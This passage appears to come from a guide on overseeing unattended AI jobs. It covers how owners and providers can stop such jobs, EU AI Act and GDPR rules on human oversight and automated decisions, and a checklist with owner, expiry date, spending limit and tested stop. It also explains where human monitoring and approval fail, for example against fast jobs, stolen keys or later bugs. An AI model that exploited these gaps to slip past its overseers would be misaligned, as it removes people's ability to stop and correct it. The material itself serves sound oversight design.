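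The owner of the machines can still end the program or switch off the power. If the machines are rented, the company that owns them can close the account, although it may not know they are running a model. Spending limits don't help much, because the owner pays for hardware and electricity rather than for each call. A faulty loop on a machine that was already busy might add almost nothing to the bill, so its owner would be more likely to notice that other jobs had slowed down.

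Many agent programs that run on people's own computers send their calls to a provider's model. The provider can't remove these programs or their timers, but it can refuse the calls.

### Human oversight in European law

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but neither article regulates individual calls. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output, and interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

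A program that ranks job applicants overnight could comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act even if nobody starts or approves any of its calls. The strictest part of the article generally requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, but even that check happens after the system has produced its output. A program that sorts tickets every night would normally not be high-risk, so the article would not apply to it.

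Article 14 doesn't apply yet. Under an amending regulation the European Union adopted in July 2026, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment system from 2026 for years without the stop procedure that Article 14 requires. The Act covers developers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

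Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

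The number of calls doesn't determine the number of decisions. A lender's program might make six calls before refusing one loan application, or decide 20 applications in a single call. A decision can also be automated when a person issues the call. If a clerk types an applicant's details into a chat window and the lender's software automatically sends out whatever answer the model gives, the decision is still automated, even though the call passes the strict reading.

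A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person is involved at the end. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Scoring applicants overnight could also count as an automated decision if the staff who see the scores in the morning nearly always follow them.

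### Approving a job or watching it

A company can have a person approve each job at the start, monitor it with the power to intervene, or do both, instead of having someone approve every call. Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring per-call approval. Approving a job takes little effort because it happens once, and it gives the company a record of who wanted the job and what it was for. But the approver hasn't seen the inputs, and the approval covers the job as it was on that day. It doesn't protect against a stolen key or a bug introduced six months later.

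Monitoring can help with those problems only if someone can act before the calls are finished. The number of calls made after a fault begins is roughly the call rate multiplied by the time needed to notice the fault and stop the job. At ten calls a second, the ticket sorter gets through its 20,000 tickets in 33 minutes. If an alert goes out after five minutes and an engineer needs another 30 to wake up, log in and stop the program, the run is already over. An agent that runs every half hour would make only one or two more calls in that time if it found nothing to do.

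For fast jobs, most of the protection has to come from checks before the run or from automatic limits. The company could have the sorter process 100 tickets first and continue only if the labels look normal, for example if no category has doubled. Monitoring works better for slower jobs, provided their mistakes can be undone. If an agent can transfer money or delete files, a single bad call may do lasting damage, so it makes sense to require approval for those actions even if everything else runs unattended.

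Neither approach stops a job that works perfectly but that nobody needs any more, because nothing goes wrong to trigger an alert and the original approval still stands. An expiry date solves this because the calls then stop unless somebody decides to continue them, as they do when a person types each request. A useful job will occasionally stop, however, because its owner forgot to renew it. If a ticket sorter stops, the support department has a slow morning. Stopping a job that screens calls to an emergency line could be far worse, so its expiry date should trigger repeated warnings to several people instead of an automatic stop.

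### A checklist for an unattended job

The right-hand column gives possible entries for the nightly ticket sorter.

| Item | What to settle before the first run | Ticket sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who understands the job and can stop it, with a deputy | Head of support systems; the deputy is an engineer on the same team |
| Purpose | Who uses the output, and for what | Support staff use the labels to assign tickets each morning |
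| Expiry date | When the job stops unless the owner renews it | Six months after the last renewal |
| Spending limit | A hard limit on a project that contains only this job, and a maximum number of calls | $60 a month and 25,000 calls a night |
| Alert | What triggers it, and who is on duty to read it | More than 22,000 calls in a night, or none; goes to the engineer on call |
| Tested stop | Written steps that someone other than the author has tried, with the time they took | Disable the timer, cancel the batch, revoke the key; rehearse every three months |
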